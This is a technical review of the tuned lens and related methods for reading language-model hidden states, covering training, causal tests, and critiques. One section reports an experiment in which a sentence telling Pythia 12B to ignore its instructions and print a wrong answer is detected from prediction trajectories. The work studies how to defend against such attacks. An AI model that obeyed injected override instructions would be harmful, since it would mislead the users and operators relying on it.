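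The penalty was higher for a translator trained on a layer with high-variance entries and applied to a layer without them than for the reverse. A plausible explanation is that such a translator has adapted to these entries, for example by using their typical values as part of its offset. Covariance similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry.

Translators trained on one model can also work on a model fine-tuned from it. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by training LLaMA 13B further on conversations. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens for each model on text from RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data. They then combined the LLaMA translators with Vicuna's unembedding and compared the result with Vicuna's own lens.

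On a set of conversations from Anthropic, Belrose and colleagues found no significant difference between the copied lens and one trained on Vicuna. On RedPajama text, the copied lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at worst 0.3 bits per byte higher. A token of English text covers about four bytes, so the gap at the worst layer is roughly one bit per token, which is not negligible. The copied lens still did much better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations that the lens uses, and they suggest that a fixed lens could help to monitor how a model changes during fine-tuning. This evidence comes from a single pair of models, and heavier retraining might change the representations more.

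### Fitting the final hidden state instead

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a very similar method in the same month. They also map a middle hidden state to something the output step can read, but they fit the map to the final hidden state and not to the final distribution. For a layer l and the last layer L, they choose the matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖A h_l − h_L‖²

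over a set of examples. This is ordinary linear regression, with no constant term. Their training set had 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia, with one random position from each, so the fit needs far less computation than 250 steps of gradient descent on a vocabulary-sized loss.

On the 48-layer GPT-2, the regression map's top word matched the model's final top word more often than direct decoding's did at every layer, and the gap was over 20 percentage points up to layer 44. The gap was wider on the 24-layer BERT, where direct decoding's match rate was close to zero in the first ten layers. In one test sentence, the model had to fill in the blank after "Aldridge had shoulder surgery in". At layer 12, direct decoding gave "cyclist" and the regression map gave "2009". The model's final answer was "september". Yom Din and colleagues also judged by hand whether the top five words at each layer were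 grammatically plausible in 50 sentences. They accepted 85.4% of the words from the regression map and 52.8% of those from direct decoding.

The two targets reward different things. Squared error counts a mistake by its size, whichever direction it points in, while KL divergence counts it by its effect on the predicted words. In the toy model, the final hidden state was (3, 3, −1, −1) and the output favoured "Lima". Here are two imperfect guesses at that vector:

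| Guess | Squared error | Top word | KL divergence from the final distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1, −3) | 8 | Lima | 0.01 bits |
| (2, 4, −1, −1) | 2 | Peru | 0.34 bits |

The second guess has the lower regression loss, although it gives the wrong word. Nearly all of the first guess's larger error lies in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. In a real model, a few high-variance entries can make up much of the squared error, so regression may mainly improve the predictions of those entries, even if they have little to do with the next word.

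Using the final hidden state as the target has advantages, however, because the regression estimates the whole vector and the model can go on computing with it. Yom Din and colleagues also fitted maps between middle layers and ran models that alternated between real layers and linear shortcuts. Some of these combinations predicted the output better than a single shortcut to the final layer. They were partly interested in speed. When they let the 24-layer GPT-2 stop early once a prediction passed a confidence threshold, and aimed for 95% agreement with the full model, the regression map saved about 3.3 layers on average and direct decoding saved about 1.4.

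A translator trained on KL divergence gives no such estimate. Pettyjohn and colleagues note that two different matrices can produce nearly the same output distributions, because their results need to agree only for hidden states the model actually produces, and only in ways that affect the output. This is a reason to be careful when interpreting the entries of A_l.

Neither group ran the other's method. Belrose and colleagues left the comparison to future work, and Yom Din and colleagues wrote that it would be valuable. KL divergence seems better for getting readings close to the model's output, and regression for replacing the skipped layers with something that uses little compute.

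Seshadri (2024), in *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions*, reduced the substitute's parameter count. For Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with hidden states of 3,072 numbers, the full regression matrices need over 292 million parameters. Seshadri replaced each matrix with two thin ones that compress the vector to 30 numbers and expand it again. With under 3% of the parameters, this version beat direct decoding in at least the first half of the layers in all three models tested. It did worse than direct decoding near the top, where the hidden state is almost in its final form and needs little more than copying, because a map through 30 numbers cannot copy the full vector.

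### Training lenses in 2026

The method has changed little since 2023. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) trains affine lenses that start at the identity and minimises the KL divergence over the full vocabulary, as Belrose and colleagues did, but it uses questions from a reading-comprehension dataset instead of general text. The most common change is to the optimiser. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) keeps the original loss and trains on eight A40 processors, but uses Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the update to each matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it.

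Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, also used Muon, with 100 million tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. Lenses for Pythia 2.8B, Qwen 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B took about 8 hours each on a single consumer graphics card. Billa compared the new Pythia lens with the official one. For each of several families of questions, such as arithmetic or geography, he recorded how often the lens's top word was the correct answer at each layer. The layer-by-layer profiles of the two lenses correlated at 0.94 to 0.99. The two lenses therefore showed answers appearing at almost the same depths, even though the new one was trained with a different optimiser, a different corpus and 50% more text. Two lenses could still match on these profiles while often showing different words for a given prompt.

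The effect of the training text is less certain. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted their maps on Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the reverse, precision on GPT-2 fell by 5.5% and 8% relative to maps fitted on the matching text. On BERT it hardly changed. Pettyjohn and colleagues changed the corpus in a preliminary test and saw negligible differences in KL divergence. They trained their lenses on millions of tokens, while Yom Din and colleagues fitted their regressions on only 9,000 examples, which may explain the different results. *Tuned Lenses*, a collection of 11 lenses for four models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, should make this easier to settle because it includes lenses trained on different corpora for the same model. OLMo-3 7B, for instance, has one lens trained on the Pile, one on educational web pages and one on the model's own pretraining mix.

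Large models need more than a new optimiser. Pettyjohn and colleagues could not train full translators for LLaMA-3.3-70B on their hardware, where the optimiser's bookkeeping alone would have taken 388 gigabytes. They restrict the matrix to the form

A_l = I + BC

where C turns the d numbers of the hidden state into r numbers and B turns these back into d. With r = 64, a translator for LLaMA-3-8B has about 528,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Unlike Seshadri's thin matrices, this form keeps the identity, so the translator can copy the hidden state and has to learn only the correction.

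They also reduced the memory needed to compute the loss, which compares two probabilities for every word in the vocabulary at every position. Using only the 256 words that the model rates most probable cut peak memory on GPT-2 small from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and barely affected the reading of the last layer, but it made the readings of early layers worse. With the top 512 words, the average divergence over the first four layers was 1.63 nats, compared with 1.02 for the full vocabulary. A lens trained this way is not penalized for probability it puts on words outside the chosen set. Adding a random sample of the remaining words, weighted so that the expected loss equals the full loss, reduced the divergence to 1.06 nats. With these savings, they trained 482 small lenses for the 70-billion-parameter model, covering the outputs of attention and feedforward networks as well as the residual stream.

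Their checks on GPT-2 small also show how much a reading can depend on how the lens was trained. With r = 384, the restricted translator has as many weights as the full one, and the two match the model's output about equally well, with average divergences of 0.539 and 0.543 nats. Yet they agree on the top word at only 79% of positions, averaged over the layers. Some of these disagreements must be near-ties between words. With r = 64, agreement with the full lens falls to 70% on average and to 57% at the earliest layer, where both lenses match the output worst. A single word at one position in an early layer is therefore weak evidence, even from a well-trained lens, and patterns over many prompts are safer evidence.

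## 2023: the first tests of whether the tuned lens reads what the model uses

A lens trained to imitate a model's output can give plausible readings even if it relies on different information than the model does. So besides measuring how well the lens's readings matched the model's output, Belrose and colleagues altered hidden states to see whether the two changed together. They also tried the lens on three practical problems.

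### How closely the readings match the output

The largest comparison covered the Pythia family and GPT-NeoX-20B. The tuned lens's readings had lower perplexity than the logit lens's at every layer of every model, and its results varied less between models. This may be because some of the logit lens's error comes from the encoding each model learned, which a translator can correct.

The tuned lens also had much lower perplexity on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT. Belrose and colleagues left out OPT-350M because it normalises the hidden state after each layer's addition instead of before each layer's computation. They designed the tuned lens mainly for models that normalise first, as most current models do. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, even the extended logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, but the tuned lens gave readable predictions for the same text at earlier layers.

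Perplexity is a partly independent check, because the lens's training never used the actual next word as a target. But a good model usually gives that word a reasonable probability, so training the lens to imitate the model also lowers the lens's perplexity.

The tuned lens also had much less marginal bias. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers, and it gave some words too much probability relative to others until almost the end of the network. The tuned lens did not show this persistent bias.

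The training objective by itself explains most of this improvement. Suppose a lens could add a separate constant to the logit of each word v. The derivative of the average KL divergence with respect to that constant is

q_l(v) − p(v)

which is the lens's average probability for the word minus the model's. Training keeps adjusting the constant until the two averages agree, so a fully trained lens of this kind would have no marginal bias on its training text. The tuned lens has less freedom than this. Its vector b_l has one number for each dimension of the hidden state, not one for each word, and normalisation comes after it. Even so, a low marginal bias is close to what anyone should expect from the loss.

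The lens therefore no longer greatly underrates certain words across all contexts, though it might still make errors that are predictable from the context.

These measurements support the claim that an affine map of the hidden state at a single position can extract a good deal of information about the model's output. To find out whether the model uses the same information, the researchers had to intervene in its computation.

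### Removing the directions that matter to the lens

If the lens depends heavily on some direction in the hidden state, removing that direction should also change the model's output. To test this, Belrose and colleagues first had to find the directions the lens depends on. An earlier method, amnesic probing, looks for the one direction whose removal reduces a model's accuracy the most. They extended it to find many directions and called the new method causal basis extraction.

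Removing a direction here means replacing the hidden state's component along it with the average value of that component over a dataset. For a direction v of length 1, the altered hidden state is

r(h, v) = h + (v·(h̄ − h)) v

where h̄ is the average hidden state. The obvious alternative is to set the component to zero, but this can give misleading results. Suppose that a component is about 40 at every position. It contains almost no information about the text, but the later layers may rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero would disrupt them, and the component would wrongly appear to hold important information. Setting it to its average changes almost nothing.

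The influence of a direction on a lens is the average KL divergence between the readings before and after removal:

σ(v) = E[ KL( lens(h) ‖ lens(r(h, v)) ) ]

In the toy model, the hidden state after the first layer was (1, 2, 0, 1), and the logit lens gave "Peru" 77%. Suppose the second number averages 1 over a corpus. Removing its direction replaces the 2 with that average, which gives (1, 1, 0, 1), and the top word becomes "Lima" with 53%. The divergence between the two readings is 0.68 bits. If the fourth number also averages 1, removing its direction has no effect at this position, because the number is already 1. A direction's influence is the average of these divergences over many positions.

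The search first finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to that one, then the most influential at right angles to both, and so on. Without the right-angle condition, every search would return the same direction. Belrose and colleagues ran the search on 131,072 tokens from the Pile. To save time, they started it from the directions that the translator's matrix stretches most. The search can miss the best direction at some step and leave the list out of order, so they sorted it by influence at the end.

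They then removed each direction from the model by running text through it up to the chosen layer, replacing the component along that direction at every position, and running the remaining layers. They measured the direction's influence on the model as the KL divergence between the normal and altered outputs.

The main result is from layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, where the extracted directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model only weakly. Such a direction would be a sign that the lens had picked up a pattern the model doesn't use.

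The model was more sensitive than the lens. Even removing directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. Part of this difference may come from the experiment's design. The researchers removed each direction from all positions at once. A lens reading depends only on the hidden state at its own position, but the model's later attention layers draw on all of them. A direction at one position may matter to the model because it contributes to predictions later in the text.

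This is evidence that the model uses what the lens reads, since the directions that influence the lens's output also affect what the later layers do. But even a poor lens would show some positive correlation, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than along others. Replacing a component with its average changes little in the lens or the model if the component hardly varies, but is likely to disturb both if it varies a lot. The correlation of 0.89 would be more informative alongside the same measurement for the logit lens or an untrained map. These differences in variation less easily explain the absence of directions that matter only to the lens.

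### Checking that the reading and the output change alike

Influence measures how much a prediction changes, but not which words become more or less likely. Removing a direction might cause large changes in both the lens's reading and the model's output, but raise the probability of "Peru" in the reading and "the" in the output. Belrose and colleagues therefore altered the hidden state and compared the changes in the reading and the output word by word. If an alteration doubles the probability of "dog" in the reading, for example, it should do something similar in the output. They call this property stimulus-response alignment, where the stimulus is the change in the reading and the response is the change in the output.

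For each word x, take the change in its log-probability in the reading, and subtract the weighted average of these changes over all words. Call the result S(x). Do the same for the output to get R(x). The weights w(x) are the model's output probabilities before the intervention, so rare words count for little. The alignment is then

Σ w(x) S(x) R(x) / √[ Σ w(x) S(x)² × Σ w(x) R(x)² ]

This is a weighted correlation. It is 1 when the reading and the output change in the same pattern, even if one changes more, and −1 when they change in opposite patterns. (In the paper the same quantity appears as a cosine in Aitchison geometry, a way of treating probability distributions as vectors.)

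The table below shows an invented intervention on the toy model and two ways the output could respond. The changes are in powers of two, so −1 means a word's probability halves and +1 means it doubles, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Word | Weight | Change in the reading | Output, response A | Output, response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 0.665 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Peru | 0.245 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
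| the | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Alignment with the reading | | | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Response A is larger than the change in the lens's reading, but both lower "Lima" relative to the other words, so the alignment is high. In response B the output also changes, but it shifts toward a word that barely changed in the reading.

The experiment used Pythia 160M. At each layer, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions for the lens and replaced the hidden state's components along all ten at once with those from a different, randomly chosen text. They altered one position at a time. The model itself produces the replacement values, so the later layers should be able to process the altered hidden state more or less normally.

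Alignment rose towards the later layers, as expected, because less computation remains between the hidden state and the output. It was higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, though the advantage seems modest. Belrose and colleagues plot the averages without quantifying the difference, and describe the tuned lens's alignment only as "somewhat higher".

The comparison between the tuned lens and the logit lens also varies both the lens and the intervention, because each lens had its own ten directions. The tuned lens may have scored higher because its readings respond more like the model does, or because its ten directions have more predictable effects on the model. Replacing the same directions for both lenses would separate the two explanations.

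Both intervention tests used small Pythia models, with 410 million and 160 million parameters, while the perplexity comparison used models with up to 20 billion. One reason was that causal basis extraction takes a lot of computation, because it finds as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, one after another, and repeats this at every layer. The results are not direct evidence about BLOOM or GPT-Neo, where direct decoding fails worst and a translator has the most to correct.

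### A repeat on GPT-2

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) repeated both tests on GPT-2. They found the one-by-one search for directions "expensive and unstable", so they computed a set of directions in a single step from the translator's matrix and the covariance of the hidden states. They also tried other interventions, including random ones.

They compared the tuned lens with their own Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens. The OCA lens keeps all the model's feedforward networks after the chosen layer but replaces the output of each later attention layer with a trained constant, so no more information can arrive from earlier positions. It has far fewer trained parameters than a tuned lens because it needs only one vector for each remaining layer.

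The OCA lens did better than the tuned lens at every layer on both tests, with every kind of intervention Li and Janson used. Its predictions were also closer to the model's output. On the 48-layer GPT-2, its prediction loss fell below 0.01 at about layer 35, and the tuned lens did not reach that level even at the last layer.

Li and Janson suggest that a tuned lens could depend on the wrong things, such as clues in the hidden state about what attention will bring in later. In the "plasma" example, the word "say" and the sentence structure hint that the model will soon copy a word from earlier in the text. A translator can learn to use such clues to raise the probability of likely words, while the model gets the word by attending to its first occurrence. Altering the clue would then change the lens's reading but hardly affect the model's output. Causal basis extraction found no direction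 with this pattern in Pythia 410M, but it examines one direction at a time and averages over all contexts, so it could miss a clue that matters only occasionally.

A lens can score higher on these tests without giving a better reading of what a layer currently predicts. The OCA lens gets its score by running all the remaining feedforward networks. If one of those networks turns countries into capitals, the lens will show the capital too early and still respond to interventions just as the model does.

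### Whether each layer improves a prediction

The intervention tests concern use. For the further claim that a layer already holds a prediction of the next word, Belrose and colleagues offer evidence that does not involve the lens at all. It builds on an argument that other researchers had made about image classifiers with residual connections. If each layer's update is small, the loss at the end is approximately

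loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_l) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∂loss/∂h_j

where the sum runs over the layers after l. The gradient ∂loss/∂h_j points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. An update that points the opposite way makes its term in the sum negative and so lowers the loss. Training should therefore encourage updates that point against the gradient, and a network with such updates would improve its prediction a little at each layer.

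They measured the cosine of the angle between updates and gradients in Pythia 6.9B on about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, so the updates tend to lower the loss. The cosines were small, at most 0.05 in magnitude, but the vectors have more than eight million entries because they cover all the positions of a text. Two random vectors of that length are almost exactly perpendicular, and only 5% of random pairs had a cosine below −0.0006.

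The result fits the view that layers gradually refine a prediction, but they could also be doing much else. A cosine of 0.05 means the part of an update lying along the gradient accounts for 0.25% of its squared length. The rest has no first-order effect on the loss. It could hold intermediate concepts, information for predicting later words, or anything else the model stores.

### Early layers and misleading examples

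The first application extends *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied what happens when a prompt contains wrong examples. Each prompt gave a language model up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, then a new case to classify. In the misleading version, the examples swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. A model that follows the pattern will mislabel the new case too.

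Halawi and colleagues applied direct decoding to 11 models on 14 datasets and a toy task. They scored each layer by calibrated accuracy, which in a two-class task counts the right label as chosen if its probability is above that label's median across the dataset. This corrects for a model's general preference for one label.

Accuracy rose similarly through the early layers whether the examples had correct or swapped labels. At the "critical layers", accuracy began to fall with swapped labels but kept rising with correct ones. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. Using only the first 16 layers raised GPT-J's average accuracy on misleading prompts from 37.4% to 47.7%, while its accuracy on correct prompts fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

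In further experiments, they changed the model itself. Switching off only the attention in GPT-J's late layers restored accuracy almost as well as dropping those layers entirely, while switching off only the feedforward networks did little. They also identified attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) that attend to the wrong labels in earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of all the heads in the model, closed on average 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts. So the evidence that late layers bring in the wrong answer doesn't come only from a readout.

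Direct decoding works too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo for this experiment. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and on GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and found the same pattern. On SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with misleading examples peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. SICK has three classes, so chance is about a third, and the early peak was only about 7 to 12 percentage points higher.

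Li and Janson later ran the experiment on the largest GPT-2 with 15 datasets. They measured the boost, which is the accuracy at the best layer minus the accuracy of the output. With misleading examples, the OCA lens gave a larger boost than the tuned lens on 11 of the 15 datasets. For sorting Wikipedia articles by topic, the boost was 28.8 percentage points with the OCA lens and 19.2 with the tuned lens. Taking the best of 48 layers inflates the boost for any lens, because chance alone will lift some layers above the output. The curves also split at similar layers across datasets, which is more convincing evidence than the size of the boosts.

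These results show that information about the right answer can be extracted from layers before the critical ones. Although the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, its middle-layer readings on these prompts favour the right label more often than the output does, so it does not simply repeat the model's final answer at every depth.

### Detecting injected instructions

A prompt injection is text that an attacker inserts into a model's input to make the model ignore its original instructions. Belrose and colleagues expected an attacked prompt to produce an unusual prediction trajectory and tested this with Pythia 12B on nine question-answering and classification tasks. Their attack added a sentence telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

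For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer and joined these numbers into one vector. They then gave the vectors to two standard algorithms for finding outliers. An isolation forest flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. The local outlier factor flags points whose surroundings are sparser than their neighbours'. They trained both algorithms only on normal prompts, so neither could learn to recognise the attack itself.

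As a baseline that needs no lens, the researchers used the Simplified Relative Mahalanobis distance on the middle layer. This is a modified version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new hidden state lies from the average normal one and gives more weight to deviations in directions where hidden states vary little.

The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that a random attacked prompt receives a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each lens, the table shows the result from the better of the two outlier algorithms, which slightly favours the lenses.

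| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Mahalanobis baseline | Model's score, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
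| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The tuned lens did better than the logit lens on seven of the nine tasks. It beat the Mahalanobis baseline only on ARC-Challenge, tied with it on six tasks, and lost to it on MC TACO and SciQ. Belrose and colleagues say in the abstract that prediction trajectories can detect malicious inputs "with high accuracy". This is true of most of the tasks, but the abstract doesn't mention the baseline, which did at least as well on eight of the nine.

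Belrose and colleagues point out that detection was nearly perfect where the attack drove accuracy well below chance. MC TACO, a set of questions about time, is an exception, because the attack almost destroyed the model's performance there, yet the tuned lens reached only 0.74 while the baseline caught every case. The trajectory contains only a few numbers per layer, so an attack can alter much of the hidden state without making those numbers unusual. The Mahalanobis distance uses the whole hidden state, but from only one layer. They suspect that combining the two methods would work better than either alone.

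Every attacked prompt contained nearly the same added sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these methods would detect attacks with different wording. It also didn't include outlier detection on the final layer's answer probabilities alone, a comparison that would show how much the earlier layers contribute. An attack detector of this kind, like the detector for sleeper agents, requires only extraction.

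### How many layers an answer takes

Some methods for speeding up language models assume that easy inputs need fewer layers than hard ones. The third application uses the same assumption to estimate how hard an input is from the number of layers it needs. Belrose and colleagues define the prediction depth of a prompt as the number of layers after which the top prediction no longer changes. If a lens shows "Peru", "Peru", "Lima", "Lima", "Lima" at five successive layers, the prediction depth is 3.

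They compared prediction depth with the iteration learned, a measure of difficulty that does not depend on any lens. The iteration learned is the training step at which a model's answer to a question stops changing. They computed it for every question in 11 multiple-choice tasks, using Pythia 12B, whose developers published 143 evenly spaced snapshots from its training. They then used the finished model to find each question's prediction depth.

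With the tuned lens, prediction depth and iteration learned were positively correlated on all 11 tasks. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.16 on RTE, a task about whether one sentence implies another, to 0.66 on PiQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations. The correlation was higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of the 11 tasks.

Most of the difference comes from two tasks, QNLI and QQP, where the logit lens's correlations were −0.10 and −0.34 and the tuned lens's were 0.41 and 0.59. Averaged over all 11 tasks, the correlations are 0.49 for the tuned lens and 0.32 for the logit lens. Without QNLI and QQP, the averages are 0.49 and 0.44. On most tasks, then, the logit lens orders questions by difficulty nearly as well as the tuned lens, whose advantage is that it did not fail badly on any of the 11.

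Of the three applications, this one comes closest to testing whether layers hold predictions, because it concerns when an answer appears and compares the lens's readings with a measure from outside the lens. Questions that the model learned early in training also tend to have readings that settle at early layers. In a related observation, once Pythia 12B has processed "It was the best of times", from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens gives very confident predictions from early layers on. Belrose and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has partly memorised the passage.

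But the correlation could also arise even if the middle layers contain no prediction. On some questions, the model's final probabilities for two answers are nearly equal, so small disturbances will change the top answer between training snapshots and between layers. Such questions would therefore have both a late iteration learned and a high prediction depth. Comparing only questions that the finished model answers with similar confidence would help rule this out.

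### Decoding the model's weights

Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to read the model's weights, with weaker results. A feedforward network adds a fixed set of learned vectors to the residual stream in varying amounts. Each vector has as many entries as a hidden state, so a lens can decode it into words. Earlier researchers had decoded these vectors directly, picked some whose words a toxicity classifier rated as harmless, and fixed them at a higher strength than usual to make a GPT-2 model less toxic. Belrose and colleagues found that most such vectors decoded to neutral words such as "the", so they switched off the most toxic vectors instead.

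Switching off the 20 vectors whose decoded words the classifier rated worst lowered the share of toxic continuations in OPT-125M from 0.50 to 0.43 when the logit lens decoded them, and to 0.39 when the tuned lens did. Perplexity hardly changed in either case. This intervention on the model suggests that the tuned lens identified the relevant vectors somewhat better. But four other models (two Pythia models, a GPT-2 and a GPT-Neo) showed no significant drop in toxicity with either lens.

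A second experiment measured whether decoded weights give coherent lists of words. Belrose and colleagues scored each list by how similar its words are in meaning, on average, according to a separate set of word vectors. They also scored lists decoded from scrambled copies of the same weights, which should contain nothing meaningful. For one set of attention weights in Pythia 125M, the results were:

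| Weights | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.075 | 0.124 |
| Scrambled | 0.070 | 0.116 |

The tuned lens raised the score of the real weights by 0.050 and that of the scrambled weights by 0.047. The gap between them grew from 0.005 to 0.008, but preliminary experiments on larger models found much less improvement. Belrose and colleagues warn that looking at the real weights alone would make the tuned lens seem far more helpful than it was. Translators are trained on hidden states rather than weights, and scrambled weights are unlike anything in their training data. Even so, the scrambled weights contained no meaning, so the translator must have made their word lists more coherent.

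## 2023 to 2024: the objection that the training target shapes the reading

Well before the tuned lens, researchers worried that a trained readout could add structure of its own. Probes had reached high accuracy on grammatical tasks, which seemed to show that language models represent grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can be when there is no grammar to find.

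### Probes that learn the task themselves

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have the tag for past-tense verbs. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify the word from the hidden state and memorise its tag.

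A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. Its success on the real tags is weak evidence about grammar, since it could have memorised most of those too. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, and by this measure the linear probe is much better, although it still memorised a lot for a single matrix.

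The control also changed how ELMo's first and second layers compared. On the real tags, the linear probe was slightly more accurate with the first layer than with the second (97.2% versus 96.6%). On the random tags, the first layer led by about six points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier to read, which could explain its small lead on the real tags.

A control score, however, depends on both the probe and the hidden state it reads. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Each random tag depends on the word's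 identity, which the hidden state contains.

### The reply of Belrose and colleagues

Belrose and colleagues, citing Hewitt and Liang, say they train translators on the model's own output because this gives no incentive to learn "extra information over and above what the model has learned". This is a good answer to the danger Hewitt and Liang demonstrated, because the random tags came from outside the model.

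But "what the model has learned" includes everything in the weights of the later layers. If layer 25 stores a table of countries and their capitals, and layer 15 holds only a country, a translator at layer 15 would match the final distribution better if it learned the table. Training therefore pushes the translator toward adding information that is in the model but not in layer 15.

In 2023, Yom Din and colleagues presented their learned map from one layer to a later one as a shortcut past the layers in between. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, described both that map and the tuned lens as affine probes trained to skip the computation after a given layer. Skipping layers saves computation, but it is a problem when the aim is to see what a layer holds. Barez and colleagues list it among the tuned lens's limitations,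 writing that the learned maps "may obscure intermediate computational steps".

How serious the problem could be follows largely from the loss function. The derivations below are reasoning with invented numbers, not experimental results.

### The best possible reading is an average

Take one hidden state h at one position. Several texts could produce this same vector and still end in different outputs, because the later layers also draw on earlier positions, which the lens does not see. Let p_c be the model's final distribution in context c, and let q be the lens's reading, which has to be the same in all these contexts. The average loss is then

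average of KL(p_c ‖ q) = average of KL(p_c ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

where p̄ is the average of the final distributions p_c, weighted by how often each context occurs. Only KL(p̄ ‖ q) depends on the lens, and it is zero when q equals p̄. So the best possible reading of h is the average final distribution over all the contexts that share h.

Suppose two equally common texts, one about Lima and the other about Nairobi, both end with "the city we talked about is", and attention copies the city's name to the last position only in a late layer. At layer 10, the last position has the same hidden state in both texts, so a lens must give the same output for both. The model's final probabilities for Lima and Nairobi are (0.9, 0.1) in the first text and (0.1, 0.9) in the second. A lens that always outputs (0.9, 0.1) has an average loss of 1.27 bits. A lens that outputs the average of the two, (0.5, 0.5),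 has a loss of 0.53 bits, which is the lowest possible average loss.

The model never outputs (0.5, 0.5), and layer 10 may hold nothing about either city at this position. A plot of the readings would still seem to show the model giving two cities equal probability and then favoring one. The reading is a correct estimate for an outside observer who sees only h and knows how the model usually continues, but it need not correspond to any estimate inside the layer.

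Different long texts almost never produce exactly the same vector. But an affine map can use only some of the differences between vectors, so a real translator still roughly averages over contexts whose differences it cannot use.

As the previous section showed, the loss drives marginal bias towards zero. This would happen whatever the layer contained, even if the lens were trained on random numbers instead of hidden states. An ideal lens would also satisfy the conservation rule for beliefs, because its reading is by construction an average of the model's final outputs. Low bias is therefore weak evidence that the layers hold well-behaved predictions.

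Averaging may also matter for a result that Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models long sequences made up of two or three different letters. The letters came from hidden Markov models, random processes whose true next-letter probabilities the researchers could calculate. They trained tuned lenses on the language models' outputs, without using the true probabilities. At intermediate layers, the lens readings were closer to the true probabilities than the language models' own outputs were.

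Balcells and colleagues reason that a lens trained this way cannot contain information about the true process beyond what the model has computed. They conclude that the early to middle layers hold a nearly optimal prediction and that later layers move away from it, perhaps because patterns learned from ordinary text take over. This may be right, but averaging could produce the same pattern. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), and the model outputs (0.6, 0.4) in half the contexts and (0.4, 0.6) in the other half. Each output is 0.029 bits from the truth. A lens that cannot predict which way the model will err gives the average, (0.5, 0.5), which is exactly right even if no layer ever held that prediction. Averaging the model's own outputs over positions with nearly the same true probabilities would test this. If that average came as close to the truth as the lens does, averaging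 could explain the result without the later layers making the prediction worse.

### Falling back on word frequencies

If a hidden state contained nothing about the output, the best reading would be the model's average output over the corpus, which is roughly a list of word frequencies with words like "the" near the top. A translator can approximate this average by shrinking the matrix's contribution and letting the constant vector b_l supply the frequencies.

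Real hidden states contain at least the current word. If an affine map can use only that word, its best reading is the average of the model's outputs after it. After "of", this would again rank "the" first.

A lens can rank common words above a rare one even when the layer holds a good deal of evidence for the rare one. Suppose the model gives "the" an average probability of 5% and "Lima" 0.01%. A lens with no other information then gives "the" 500 times the probability of "Lima". If the hidden state contains evidence that multiplies the odds of "Lima" against "the" by 100, the lens still gives "the" 5 times the probability, and "Lima" does not appear in a plot of the top words.

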